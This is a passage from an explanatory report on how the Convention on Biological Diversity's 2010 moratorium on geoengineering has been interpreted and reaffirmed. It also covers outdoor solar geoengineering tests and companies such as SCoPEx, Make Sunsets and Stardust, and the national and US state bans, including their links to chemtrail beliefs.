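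Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, writes more mildly that the decision "discourages" large-scale geoengineering. Hassan works for a group that promotes public deliberation about solar geoengineering and followed the CBD talks in 2024. But HOME Alliance still referred in November 2026 to a "de facto moratorium on all climate geoengineering approaches".

The two sides are mostly describing different parts of the same text. The paragraph has the content of a moratorium, since it asks states to prevent an activity until conditions are met, but it has the legal force of advice. "Discourages" therefore understates what the paragraph asks for, while "moratorium", without the words "de facto", overstates its legal force. ETC Group went further, claiming that CBD decisions "apply in every intergovernmental forum", but no rule of law gives them that effect. Ministers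 who agreed to something in Nagoya might have felt awkward opposing it at the climate talks a month later, but they were free to do so.

Paragraph 8(w) mentions two articles of the treaty that do bind the parties. Article 3 contains the duty not to damage other countries' environments. Article 14 requires parties, "as far as possible and as appropriate", to assess projects likely to cause significant harm to biodiversity, to consult states that might suffer from them, and to warn those states of imminent danger. A party that began spraying the stratosphere without an assessment could therefore break the treaty, whatever the status of paragraph 8(w), but one that went ahead after a careful assessment might comply with Article 14 while ignoring the paragraph.

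HOME Alliance has tried to strengthen the ban by citing the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change, which it reads as requiring states to take account of their other environmental treaties when they act on climate. That argument helps with Articles 3 and 14 but does much less for paragraph 8(w), which is only an invitation and would not become binding because a state had to take it into account.

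None of this binds the United States, which signed the CBD in 1993 but has never ratified it. Paragraph 8 also invites "other Governments" to consider its guidance, so it addresses the United States too. ETC Group wrote in 2010 that the United States typically adhered to CBD decisions. That adherence was voluntary, and it gave no assurance that later administrations or American companies would do the same.

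### Four definitions and five replies

At the next COP, in Hyderabad in October 2012, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted decision XI/20, *Climate-related geoengineering*. It reaffirmed paragraph 8(w) and listed four definitions of geoengineering without choosing between them.

The first definition is the 2010 footnote. The second, from the secretariat's studies, covers deliberate interventions in the planetary environment of a nature and scale intended to counteract climate change or its impacts. The third, from the IPCC, covers any deliberate large-scale manipulation of the planetary environment. The fourth covers only technological efforts to stabilise the climate by intervening directly in the Earth's energy balance.

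The choice of definition affects which technologies count as geoengineering. Thinning high clouds fits the other three definitions much better than it fits the footnote. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air fit the footnote and the secretariat's definition, but they do not intervene directly in the energy balance. The IPCC's short definition requires no climate purpose, so it could include a huge scheme to change rainfall. By keeping all four, the members avoided an argument in which some states would have had to accept the name "geoengineering" for projects they supported, and they left every government free to use the definition that suited it.

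The members noted that no single geoengineering method met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and that large gaps remained in scientists' knowledge of the effects on biodiversity. They also invited parties to report what they had done to carry out paragraph 8(w), which is the closest the ban has come to having a compliance check.

The secretariat sent the request in November 2013 and again in February 2015. Estonia, France and the United Kingdom answered the first time. Bolivia, Canada, France and the United Kingdom answered the second time, though France and the United Kingdom mostly repeated what they had already sent. In total, five of more than 190 parties replied.

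The replies contained little about enforcement. Estonia said it was conducting no large-scale studies and that its ordinary law on environmental impact assessment would apply to any project that might have significant effects. The United Kingdom described its existing regulations and listed its research projects. France sent a note from a biodiversity research foundation, which reported no small-scale geoengineering experiments but mentioned about ten years of work on places where iron fertilizes the sea naturally, which allows researchers to study fertilization without adding iron.

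Canada reported that it had supported the 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, but it has still not accepted the amendment. It also said that it was contributing to an international comparison of geoengineering models and still investigating the 2012 iron releases near Haida Gwaii. Bolivia argued that geoengineering violated the rights of Mother Earth and that nobody should use it. According to the secretariat's summary of the replies, none of the five pointed to a law passed specifically to carry out paragraph 8(w).

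Germany did not reply, although its ministries had fought over the LOHAFEX experiment. Many of the governments that did not reply probably had no geoengineering to report, and small environment ministries receive many such requests. But a state that had ignored the paragraph could have failed to reply just as easily as one that had observed it, so the reporting record is very little evidence of compliance. It does show that most governments did not treat the question as urgent.

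The members recorded the result at the thirteenth COP, in Cancún in December 2016. Decision XIII/14 notes that "very few Parties responded" and invites the others to provide information "where relevant", according to the text on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties. It sets no deadline and does not criticise anyone for failing to reply.

The same decision says that more research across disciplines is needed to understand how geoengineering would affect ecosystems and societies. ETC Group (2016) presented the Cancún outcome as a reaffirmation of the moratorium, directed at people who saw geoengineering as a shortcut to the temperature goals of the previous year's Paris Agreement. Supporters of research could quote the passage on the need for research. The reaffirmation and that passage are compatible, since scientists can study likely impacts with models and natural examples, but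 the decision did not specify whether this research should include more outdoor experiments.

### Cali and the Saudi objection

The members adopted a further decision on biodiversity and climate change in 2018. They failed to reach consensus on the subject at the fifteenth COP in 2022, and their scientific advisory body also failed to in 2023 (Fernández Pradel, 2024, *COP16*). At the sixteenth COP, in Cali, Colombia, in late 2024, Pacific island states proposed that the new decision reaffirm the earlier ones on geoengineering. These states have reason to take seriously the arguments both for and against geoengineering, since rising seas threaten them and their waters are an obvious place for marine experiments.

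Paragraph 6 of the resulting decision, 16/22, contains the reaffirmation. The chair's final draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024), also cites the 2010 and 2012 decisions in its opening lines. In paragraph 20, the members again asked for information. Eight years earlier, they had noted that few members had answered the previous requests.

Some governments had wanted a stronger text. The draft preamble expressed deep concern about "the growth of uncontrolled geoengineering field experiments". ETC Group (2024) reports that Saudi Arabia alone objected to the passage in the closing plenary, and that the other members had to delete it. ETC Group attributes the objection to Saudi Arabia's interest in oil and in technologies that might let countries keep burning it. This is a campaigner's account of an opponent's motives, but the deletion is consistent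 with the COP's need for consensus, which makes paragraph 8(w) hard to strengthen as well as hard to remove.

The loss had little legal effect because a preamble creates no duties, but it meant the members reaffirmed a ban on geoengineering without saying publicly that anyone might be testing its limits.

### Panama and Yerevan

The next round began in Panama in October 2025, when the scientific advisory body adopted ten recommendations for the seventeenth COP. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental talks, described the negotiations as challenging at times. The meeting left some text in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. On the last day Denmark, supported by eleven other countries, complained that delegates had bracketed entire sets of requests to the secretariat, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report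 for 24 October 2025* (2025).

An early Convention on Biological Diversity draft of the climate text, from Panama, opens with work on guidelines for using ecosystems to adapt to climate change and reduce the risk of disasters. Geoengineering does not seem to have been the text's main subject. The draft's list of earlier decisions includes XI/19 and XI/21 from 2012 but omits XIII/14 and XI/20, the decision on geoengineering. Omitting them did not repeal them, and the draft did recall the Cali decision, which reaffirms the ban.

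The seventeenth COP, held in Yerevan, Armenia, closed on 31 October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries agreed on all the major texts and that biodiversity and climate change was among the subjects they formally negotiated. The hardest arguments were about money. Power Shift Africa's *Biodiversity*, a late-November review of the outcome, lists agriculture, indigenous peoples and local communities, and the use of genetic data as the issues that kept delegates up late at the end of the meeting.

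The evidence suggests that the Yerevan meeting left paragraph 8(w) in place. Removing it would have required the consent of the Pacific states that had defended it two years earlier. Eight days after the meeting closed, HOME Alliance was still asking governments to uphold a moratorium that it called "repeatedly reaffirmed". The coalition campaigns on this paragraph and would have had strong reason to protest if the meeting had weakened it. This evidence is indirect and does not establish whether the Yerevan decision restated the ban, added to it or did not mention it.

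The members' next chance to change the paragraph will be in Quito in 2028. The definition they adopted in 2010 was meant to last only until they found a better one.

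## Solar geoengineering tests and companies under the moratorium

In October 2010, the same month the CBD's members adopted paragraph 8(w), British scientists began a research project that included plans for an outdoor test of solar geoengineering. Researchers and companies have since proposed a handful of such tests, all far too small to cool the planet. Public opposition stopped the best-known ones, and paragraph 8(w) seems to have played little part in stopping them.

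### A hose in Norfolk

The British project was SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. Its engineers wanted to know whether a balloon 20 kilometres up could hold a hose for pumping particles from the ground into the stratosphere. They planned to test a smaller version first. A helium balloon over a disused airfield in Norfolk would lift a hose to one kilometre, and a pump would push about 150 litres of water up it. The water would have had no effect on the climate, but the test would have shown the engineers how the balloon and hose behaved in the wind.

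The team announced the test in September 2011, but the public research councils funding the project soon postponed it to allow more consultation. ETC Group and dozens of other organisations asked the government to cancel the test, citing the CBD decision among their reasons. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, called it off. He said the main reasons were that nobody had agreed on rules for such experiments and that two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar technology. The laboratory and computer work continued.

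Paragraph 8(w) gave the campaigners a political argument but a weak legal one. It covers activities that may affect biodiversity, and about a bathtub of water would not. The campaigners worried that the hose was a step towards a delivery system. A ban on development would have covered that step, but paragraph 8(w) does not mention building equipment.

### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, would have sent a balloon with instruments and propellers to an altitude of about 20 kilometres. The balloon would have released up to two kilograms of a mineral dust such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, to form a plume roughly a kilometre long. It would then have flown back through the plume to measure how the particles spread, clumped together and reacted with the surrounding air.

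The team planned a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021, to test the equipment without releasing anything. In February that year, the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the Nordic countries and Russia, objected together with three Swedish environmental groups. They objected mainly to what the flight, harmless in itself, would lead to. They argued that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also complained that the organisers had not consulted the Saami or the Swedish authorities.

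The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew in March 2021. Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight, and the university abandoned the whole experiment in 2024. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) describes years of controversy over governance and consent before that decision.

Sweden belongs to the CBD, but its government never had to decide whether paragraph 8(w) allowed the experiment. The paragraph would have been a weak basis for stopping a flight that released nothing. Even the later release of two kilograms might have qualified for the research exception if it had a proper environmental assessment. The outcome frustrated supporters of research for this reason. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021) described the proposed experiments as "tiny in physical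 scale and strength of perturbation".

Other experiments went ahead with less attention. DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026) counts two completed outdoor releases of aerosols since 2008, one in Russia and one in Britain. In Britain, the independent researcher Andrew Lockley sent up a balloon in September 2022 that released a few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide, and the public learned of it only months later. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a general pattern in which publicly visible experiments meet strong resistance while similar efforts advance less visibly. If that is right, opposition has partly favoured secretive experiments over open ones such as SCoPEx, whose team published its plans and submitted them to an outside committee.

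### Balloons for sale

Make Sunsets, a small American company, releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells the supposed effect as "cooling credits". It fills each balloon with sulphur dioxide and a lifting gas, and the balloon expands as it rises until it bursts. If it bursts in the stratosphere, the sulphur dioxide turns into reflective droplets. The company launched its first balloons in Mexico in 2022 without official permission, and they carried no instruments to measure their altitude. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban, and the company moved its launches to the United States.

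By February 2026 the company claimed to have launched 213 balloons, according to DW. It told the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, a figure cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the Earth by about half a degree, released millions of tons.

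The launches show a weakness in the wording of the CBD decision. They would fail the research exception, because the company is selling a product, not gathering specific scientific data. But the definition of geoengineering covers only interventions "on a large scale", and 213 balloons are nowhere near that. If small releases fall outside the definition, the paragraph does not restrict them, whether they are commercial or scientific. The United States is not a party to the CBD in any case. The company may stop for financial reasons. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

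### Britain pays for outdoor work

In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency, committed about £57 million ($78 million) to research on cooling the climate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists 26 ARIA projects running from 2026 to 2029, including computer modelling, ethics and the study of volcanoes. The SPICE funders had been reluctant to support outdoor experiments, but ARIA funds a limited number of small ones on questions that researchers cannot answer with models.

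The programme ARIA announced in May 2025 included five projects with outdoor work. One team planned to pump seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. Others planned to spray seawater mist and study its effect on clouds. A Cambridge team proposed to send milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere by balloon, expose it to the air there and bring it back without releasing any. ARIA required the teams to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor experiment.

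These conditions closely resemble those of the research exception in paragraph 8(w). ARIA may have chosen them independently of the CBD, since any cautious funder might set similar rules. But a public agency in a CBD member state has in effect accepted that a "controlled setting" can be outdoors. Australia, another member, has done the same by letting researchers spray seawater over the Great Barrier Reef to brighten clouds and protect the coral.

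### Stardust

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company that three physicists founded in 2023, has raised $75 million from investors, almost as much as the budget of ARIA's entire programme. Most of the money came from a $60 million round in October 2025. The company hopes to sell governments a complete system of particles, aircraft equipment and monitoring, and has hired lobbyists in Washington.

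Stardust kept its particles secret until May 2026, and outside scientists had to sign nondisclosure agreements to study its technology. It then published six papers, not yet peer reviewed, describing spheres of amorphous silica half a micron wide, according to *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026). A second version has a calcium carbonate core to reflect more sunlight. A 2023 presentation to investors proposed full-scale deployment as soon as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, but the company has said that the presentation no longer reflects its thinking. *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* (Meyer, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the company still said its technology would be ready by the end of the decade.

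Stardust's statements about outdoor tests have changed several times. In the 2023 presentation, the company told investors that it had already run low-altitude experiments with "test particles". According to SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in a public tracker of experiments, the company later described these experiments as checks of measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows. In a statement to Undark (2025), chief executive Yanai Yedvab promised that any test of the particles would be "contained" and "non-dispersive", and that the company would publish information about it.

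The startup planned to fly a modified jet at about 18 kilometres, draw in stratospheric air and expose the particles to it inside the aircraft. E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* reported that such tests could begin as soon as April 2026. But in February 2026 Yedvab said there would be no outdoor testing for now, and SRM360 lists no current plans.

Stardust has also set out conditions for going further. *From Particles to Policy*, a May 2026 paper by Yahav, Spector and colleagues, calls deployment premature and proposes four phases of testing. Three of its four authors work for the company, and the fourth, the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, consults for it. The first phase would use minimal quantities with negligible environmental impact and would have to comply with national environmental rules. In the second, two or three states would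 release small amounts of tagged particles and try to identify each other's particles in samples from the stratosphere.

More states would join in the third phase. The releases would grow but stay too small to affect the climate detectably, and the participants would practise catching a state that broke its commitments. Only the fourth phase might measurably affect the climate. Governments or international bodies should lead it, and it should begin only after the earlier phases had demonstrated safety and someone had authority to coordinate the work. Yedvab told DW that Stardust would work only with governments that had adequate regulation.

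These are the company's own promises, and nobody outside it can enforce them. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* points out that Stardust published its principles after years of development, so they could not have guided that work. It adds that such a company has a financial incentive to find that its technology should be used. Tagging particles would make it easier to trace who had released what, but the proposed monitoring has a similar problem, because it depends on engineered particles like the ones Stardust wants to sell. Waxman and the three employees argued for such measurement again in December, in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026).

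Scientists disagree about the quality of Stardust's research. The physicist David Keith, who helped lead SCoPEx, liked the work on particle coatings but said in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* that a new material carries more unknown risks than sulphate. He also thought the dispersal method was still a few orders of magnitude away from what deployment would need. Ali Akherati of Reflective, a nonprofit that promotes solar geoengineering research, noted that Stardust had measured its particles' chemistry at room temperature. Akherati said that in the stratosphere, sulphuric acid would condense on the silica and give it a surface much like that of the sulphate particles it was meant to improve on.

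A test inside a jet would fit the phrase "controlled setting" better than any other test described here. Israel, where the company has its headquarters, is a CBD member. It could probably allow the test under paragraph 8(w) after an environmental assessment, because the research exception does not expressly exclude commercial experiments. The second phase is harder to fit into the exception, because nobody can control particles once they disperse in the stratosphere.

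### Two failures in Nairobi

Governments have twice tried to start a wider discussion at the UN Environment Assembly, which includes every UN member state. Lazard notes that neither proposed resolution passed. Delegations did much of the bargaining in private, so accounts of their positions come largely from observers.

In 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries, including Mexico and Senegal, asked for a UN report on geoengineering and possible ways to govern it. The proposal covered both carbon removal and solar geoengineering. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. They preferred to leave assessment to the IPCC and resisted language that could lead to new international rules. The European Union wanted the text to mention precaution, which the United States would not accept. Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

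In 2024 Switzerland made a narrower proposal, for an expert group to examine the risks and possible benefits of solar geoengineering alone. This time, states that wanted tighter restrictions also opposed it. African governments, Colombia, Mexico and some Pacific island states feared that an expert group would make the technology look like a legitimate option. They wanted the text to support non-use and recall the CBD's decisions. African environment ministers had already called in 2023 for a global mechanism to ensure non-use. The United States and Saudi Arabia were among the states that rejected such language. Negotiators reduced the proposal to collecting existing information, but could not agree on that either.

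An expert group might have been a first step towards meeting paragraph 8(w)'s conditions on science and international control, yet some of the moratorium's firmest supporters opposed the group. Their opposition makes sense if they never want the conditions to be met, but in that case they regard the moratorium as a permanent ban.

### The proposed non-use agreement

The campaign for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering has sought a permanent ban since 2022. It asks governments to promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy the technology or support it in international institutions. By 2024 more than 490 academics and 1,900 civil society organisations supported the call, according to Gupta and colleagues, several of whom belong to the campaign.

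The proposal would close several gaps in paragraph 8(w) by covering equipment such as the SPICE hose and banning outdoor experiments of any size. A ban on patents would also weaken the business plans of companies like Stardust. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such an agreement could begin the way the 1997 landmines treaty did. A few willing governments and a large civil society movement created that treaty over the opposition of powerful states, and it influenced American policy even though the United States never joined. But armies had used landmines for decades and campaigners could point to the victims, so persuading governments to act on solar geoengineering, which has no victims yet, is harder.

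The research field has grown. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described the summit as still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

### What precaution requires

Hardly anyone in this debate argues for deploying solar geoengineering now, and Stardust does not either. The dispute is over whether precaution should also rule out research that might one day support deployment.

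In November 2026, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Aarti Gupta and other researchers argued for non-use of solar geoengineering, which they think should rule out development and outdoor experiments. According to the University of Amsterdam, they find four misconceptions in a decade of official assessments, including the UN Environment Programme's May 2026 paper in favour of continued research. One is that more research can solve problems that are not gaps in knowledge, such as who would control a system that later generations could not safely switch off. Another is that precaution permits experiments, when the researchers think it should restrain them. The other two are that calling for restrictions silences debate and that taking part in discussions about research can replace the power to decide.

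They present this as a matter of law as well as policy. They argue that precaution is part of the care states already owe under international law, and that it ordinarily means restraining an activity until evidence shows its risks are acceptable. One of them, the ecologist Wolfgang Cramer, argues that only full deployment could show what solar geoengineering would do to the climate and ecosystems.

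The SAI (stratospheric aerosol injection) Research Roadmap, which Reflective published in September 2026, is the most detailed reply so far. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026), Reflective's Dakota Gruener compares the roadmap to a series of clinical trials. The field is now in Phase 0, which uses models, laboratory work and existing observations. Phase 1 would add outdoor releases totalling about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, to observe how particles form and grow. Phase 2 would involve a larger, sustained release to see how winds carry the particles around the globe. Phase 3 would be "monitored cooling", a slow increase that operators could pause or reverse. Reaching a decision on Phase 3 would take at least ten years and $370 million.

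Gruener says that current models disagree by about a factor of two on how much cooling a given amount of sulphur would produce, and that about 40 per cent of the disagreement comes from how the particles form and grow. Phase 1 could reduce the uncertainty by roughly a quarter, and the reduction could reach two-thirds by the end of Phase 2. If models predicted between 0.5 and 1 degree of cooling from a programme, for example, these reductions would narrow the 0.5-degree range to about 0.38 degrees after Phase 1 and about 0.17 degrees after Phase 2.

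This partly answers Cramer's objection, since ten tonnes would not noticeably change the climate. But the objection still stands for regional rainfall, because the figures describe only the strength of the cooling. Better knowledge of the particles would improve rainfall models without testing their predictions. The first direct test would come in Phase 3, which is low-level deployment.

Paragraph 8(w) would therefore apply to the Roadmap before Phase 3. A CBD member could defend the Phase 1 releases as small and controlled, though opponents would dispute both descriptions. Phase 2 involves a sustained release that winds would carry around the world, which is neither small nor controlled. It could go ahead only if the member decided that the moratorium's conditions had been met or disregarded the guidance.

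Supporters of research also argue that ignorance does not prevent deployment, because a government facing deadly heat might start spraying even if it knew little about the consequences. Yedvab told DW that the worst outcome would be for governments to find in a decade that they need the technology but the research is unfinished. Yedvab has a commercial reason to say so, but others make a similar case. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), which ARIA funded, observes that states without technical expertise may negotiate from a weaker position, whether they want to deter deployment or enable it.

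Advocates of non-use can answer that states could still run models, study volcanic eruptions and watch the stratosphere for unauthorised releases. But states would lack what scientists can learn only by releasing material, which the Roadmap treats as very important. Advocates of non-use can also argue that a programme with investors, staff and a ten-year plan becomes hard to stop. In response, Gruener proposes checkpoints between phases, with criteria that independent people agree in advance. If the evidence fails to meet them, researchers repeat the work or the programme ends. The Roadmap does not say who these people would be or what would give them the power to end the programme.

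The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from Stardust. In Bruggink, Low and colleagues' *Solar geoengineering for profit*, campaigners for non-use asked why supporters of geoengineering were surprised when the company announced its $60 million. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an American campaign group, told SRM360 that the US government's failure to fund public research had left a vacuum for private companies to fill. Neither side can show what would have happened otherwise. Still, investors put $75 million into Stardust without any published test of its particles in the stratosphere, so stopping public experiments is evidently not enough to keep private money out.

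## National and state bans: Mexico, Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida

In January 2023 Mexico's government announced that it would not allow solar geoengineering experiments in the country, in response to Make Sunsets' unauthorised balloon launches in Baja California Sur. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have since passed laws against geoengineering and weather modification.

### Mexico's announcement

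The environment ministry, Semarnat, and the national science council, Conacyt, made the announcement together. Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023) cites as grounds the precautionary principle and the 2010 CBD moratorium, which it describes as still in force. Few governments have given paragraph 8(w) as a reason for domestic action.

The two agencies were less clear about what they would forbid. Their headline ruled out experiments, but they then promised a "strategy" from Semarnat to prohibit such practices and said the government would stop large-scale ones, which would not include releasing a few balloons. Conacyt was to review the scientific literature to expose the grave risks of solar geoengineering, so it had apparently decided what the review would find before starting it.

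In March 2023 a ministry spokeswoman said Mexico had set no date for the ban to take effect, according to The Jakarta Post's *Mexico to ban controversial solar geoengineering* (2023). In April the agencies repeated at a public forum that they would not permit experiments, but said they were still studying which legal measures they needed (Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática en la experimentación* (2023)). They also argued that any project required the free, prior and informed consent of the communities whose land it used. This argument supports stopping a company that did not seek consent, but a project that had obtained it would meet the requirement.

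C2G, an initiative on the governance of climate-altering technologies, published slides titled *Geoingenieria Climatica* in which Agustín Ávila Romero, who was in charge of the government's climate institute, took a more cautious position than that of the January announcement. Ávila said the Convention on Biological Diversity could apply to geoengineering but had no direct link to it, and he proposed a national agreement on stratospheric aerosols.

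No binding rule appears to have followed. Carabajal, in *No governance is governance*, a study of the debate in Latin America, calls the Mexican step an announced "intention to ban", which seems accurate. The announcement still led Make Sunsets to promise to stop operating in Mexico.

### The three state laws

The physicist David Keith called Mexico's planned ban unenforceable, because no law can forbid putting sulphur in the stratosphere when every commercial flight does it. The American states avoided this problem by making the legality of a release depend on its purpose.

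Tennessee was the first of the three states to enact a ban. Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 709* (2024), in force since July 2024, prohibits the intentional release, by any means, of chemicals, substances or apparatus into the air within the state if the "express purpose" is to change the temperature, the weather or the strength of sunlight. That is its only operative sentence, and it has no research exception or reporting requirement. Legislators added the ban to the state's air pollution law, under which a knowing violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $10,000 a day, and civil penalties can reach $25,000 a day.

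The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 46* (2025) took effect in August 2025. It uses nearly the same words as Tennessee's law and adds "climate" to the list of things nobody may try to affect. It exempts fire retardants, as well as seeds, fertilizers and pesticides that aircraft release below 1,000 feet for farming or forestry, but it does not exempt research. The purpose test would have excluded most of the exempted releases anyway, because a pilot who drops fertilizer is not trying to change the weather. The exemptions were probably there to reassure farmers and foresters.

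The Louisiana act sets no penalty of its own, although the general penalties in the state's environmental law may apply. Residents can report suspicious activity to the environment department, which must publish the reports. Under the act, the reports are for data collection, and the department is not required to investigate them.

Florida's law is the harshest. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-157* (2025), in force since July 2025, forbids releasing any substance or apparatus "for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate, or intensity of sunlight". A violation is a felony with a fine of up to $100,000, and a pilot faces a fine of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison. The environment department must accept reports from the public and investigate those that warrant it.

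Since October 2025, Florida's public-use airports have also had to report monthly on any aircraft carrying equipment that could be used for such releases, including when it lands, takes off or refuels. The state's transportation department cannot fund projects at an airport that fails to comply.

Before its ban, Florida required weather modification operators to hold a licence, prove they could pay for damage, give public notice and file reports. The new law repealed these requirements, along with the environment department's duty to run a programme of study and experimentation in weather modification. The Louisiana Legislature's digest of the bill confirms that Louisiana repealed its licensing system too. In both states, the ban replaced supervision that existed at least in law.

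### What "express purpose" covers

The Florida wording has no threshold, so releasing a gram of sulphur dioxide to dim the sun is the same offence as releasing a tonne. Make Sunsets' launches would therefore be illegal in Florida, even though they probably fall outside the CBD's definition.

Cloud seeding is the main established activity that the three laws forbid. Its purpose is to affect the weather, and none of the laws exempts it.

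Read literally, the wording also covers things that legislators cannot have had in mind. A Miami restaurant that sprays mist over its terrace on a hot day releases a substance into the atmosphere for the express purpose of lowering the temperature, although no prosecutor is likely to bring that case.

Small experiments are harder to classify. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists the Tennessee and Florida laws as bans on implementation, not research. This is correct for computer models and laboratory work, which release nothing outdoors. For outdoor work, it depends on how a court understands the researchers' purpose. The SCoPEx team could have argued that it only wanted to measure how its dust behaved, not to affect sunlight. A team that sprays sea salt into a cloud to see whether the cloud becomes brighter could not argue this, since its experiment works only if the sunlight changes.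 Few universities would risk a felony charge over an experiment that might be illegal.

The same test excludes nearly everything people do to the climate. Coal-fired power stations warm the planet and sulphur from ships' fuel cools it, but the operators of the power stations and ships don't release these gases to change the climate. Each state's law also applies only within its borders, so particles released from an aircraft over the Atlantic could drift through the stratosphere above Florida without anyone breaking Florida law.

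### The chemtrail belief

Water vapour in jet exhaust can freeze at high altitude and leave a long white trail of ice crystals. Since the 1990s some people have believed that these trails, which they call "chemtrails", are chemicals sprayed in secret. Axios' *Louisiana among at least 12 states seeking "chemtrail" ban* (2025) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has said chemtrails are not real.

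Belief in chemtrails shaped all three state laws, though none of them contains the word. Tennessee's legislators wrote in their preamble that "it is documented" that the federal government, or others working for it, may conduct geoengineering experiments by dispersing chemicals. Louisiana's legislators used the word "chemtrails" when they debated their bill. One of the bill's supporters, Representative Coates, claimed to have seen documents involving at least nine federal agencies and said the chemicals included aluminium and barium, according to the Latin Times. She did not name the agencies or describe the documents. The Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration have repeatedly denied running such programmes.

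The belief also helps explain the reporting duties. A state worried about a start-up with balloons or a university experiment could require the organisers to apply for permission. Hotlines for residents and monthly lists of aircraft are more useful for catching someone who sprays in secret. SRM360 expressed sympathy for the Florida officials who would have to inspect any plane that a passer-by found suspicious at a remote airport.

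Real events probably also contributed. News From The States' *Tennessee ‘chemtrail’ bill set for House circuit described as ‘nonsense’* suggests that Tennessee's bill may have been a reaction to a 2022 federal law directing the White House science office to work with NASA on climate intervention research. In Louisiana, WBRZ's *Senate bill to ban weather modifications moves forward, despite scientists debunking 'conspiracy'* (2025) described the bill as aimed at acts such as cloud seeding. Legislators didn't have to believe in chemtrails to vote for these laws, and people who did could cite real research plans as evidence.

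### Sponsors and critics

The sponsor of Florida's ban, Senator Ileana Garcia, said there was "a lot of unauthorized activity" that neither the federal government nor the states regulated, and mentioned solar geoengineering and cloud seeding among her concerns. The Daily Climate's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments* reports that Governor Ron DeSantis backed the Senate's version of the bill and criticised the House's for potentially allowing geoengineering. Garcia was largely right about federal law, which requires people who modify the weather to report it but does not otherwise restrict them. But Florida did regulate at least cloud seeding, through a licensing law that her bill repealed.

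Tennessee's legislators also wrote that the risks of broad-scale geoengineering to health and the environment were "currently not well understood", a reason that does not depend on whether secret spraying is happening. The CBD's members had said much the same in 2010.

Critics mainly complain that the states have banned something nobody was doing. Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at UCLA, made this point about such bills in Seed Daily. *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, says Florida presents its law as a success in stopping climate intervention, and argues that a ban on floating rocks would have the same record. The federation also objects that the bans rule out techniques that have not been properly studied and might later save lives.

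The complaint that these laws forbid something that is not happening would apply to every preemptive ban, and it is not quite accurate, because the laws also cover cloud seeding. The objection about research is stronger. The University of Houston Law Center (2026) found that the existing bans had undermined legitimate research and imposed unnecessary compliance costs on businesses. It argues for permits instead, which would stop unauthorised releases while still allowing supervised research. If its findings are right, the laws have done harm, even though the spraying that many of their supporters feared does not exist.

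### Enforcement

It is unclear whether any of the three states has prosecuted anyone. Florida's claim of success is not evidence that it has enforced its law, since the skies would look the same if it never had.

Tennessee legislators asked the attorney general whether the state could enforce its ban in airspace under federal control. *TN Opinion No. 25-06* (Skrmetti, Rice and Kernodle, 2025) concludes that this depends on where the activity is based. The state can probably act against people who seed clouds from the ground, because states control what happens on their land and no federal law substantively regulates weather modification.

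Aircraft are a harder case. The federal Clean Air Act stops states from setting their own standards for aircraft emissions. In the lawyers' view, this mainly covers engine exhaust and may not apply to a substance that a crew releases on purpose. But federal law also gives the Federal Aviation Administration control over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace, and a court might find that a state prosecution interfered with that control. The lawyers' opinion is only advice, and a court could disagree with it.

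Tennessee's law is therefore legally strongest when applied to cloud seeding from a hillside, and weakest when applied to the engine exhaust that produces the trails people complain about. Exhaust would fail the law's purpose test anyway, because airlines do not burn fuel to change the weather.

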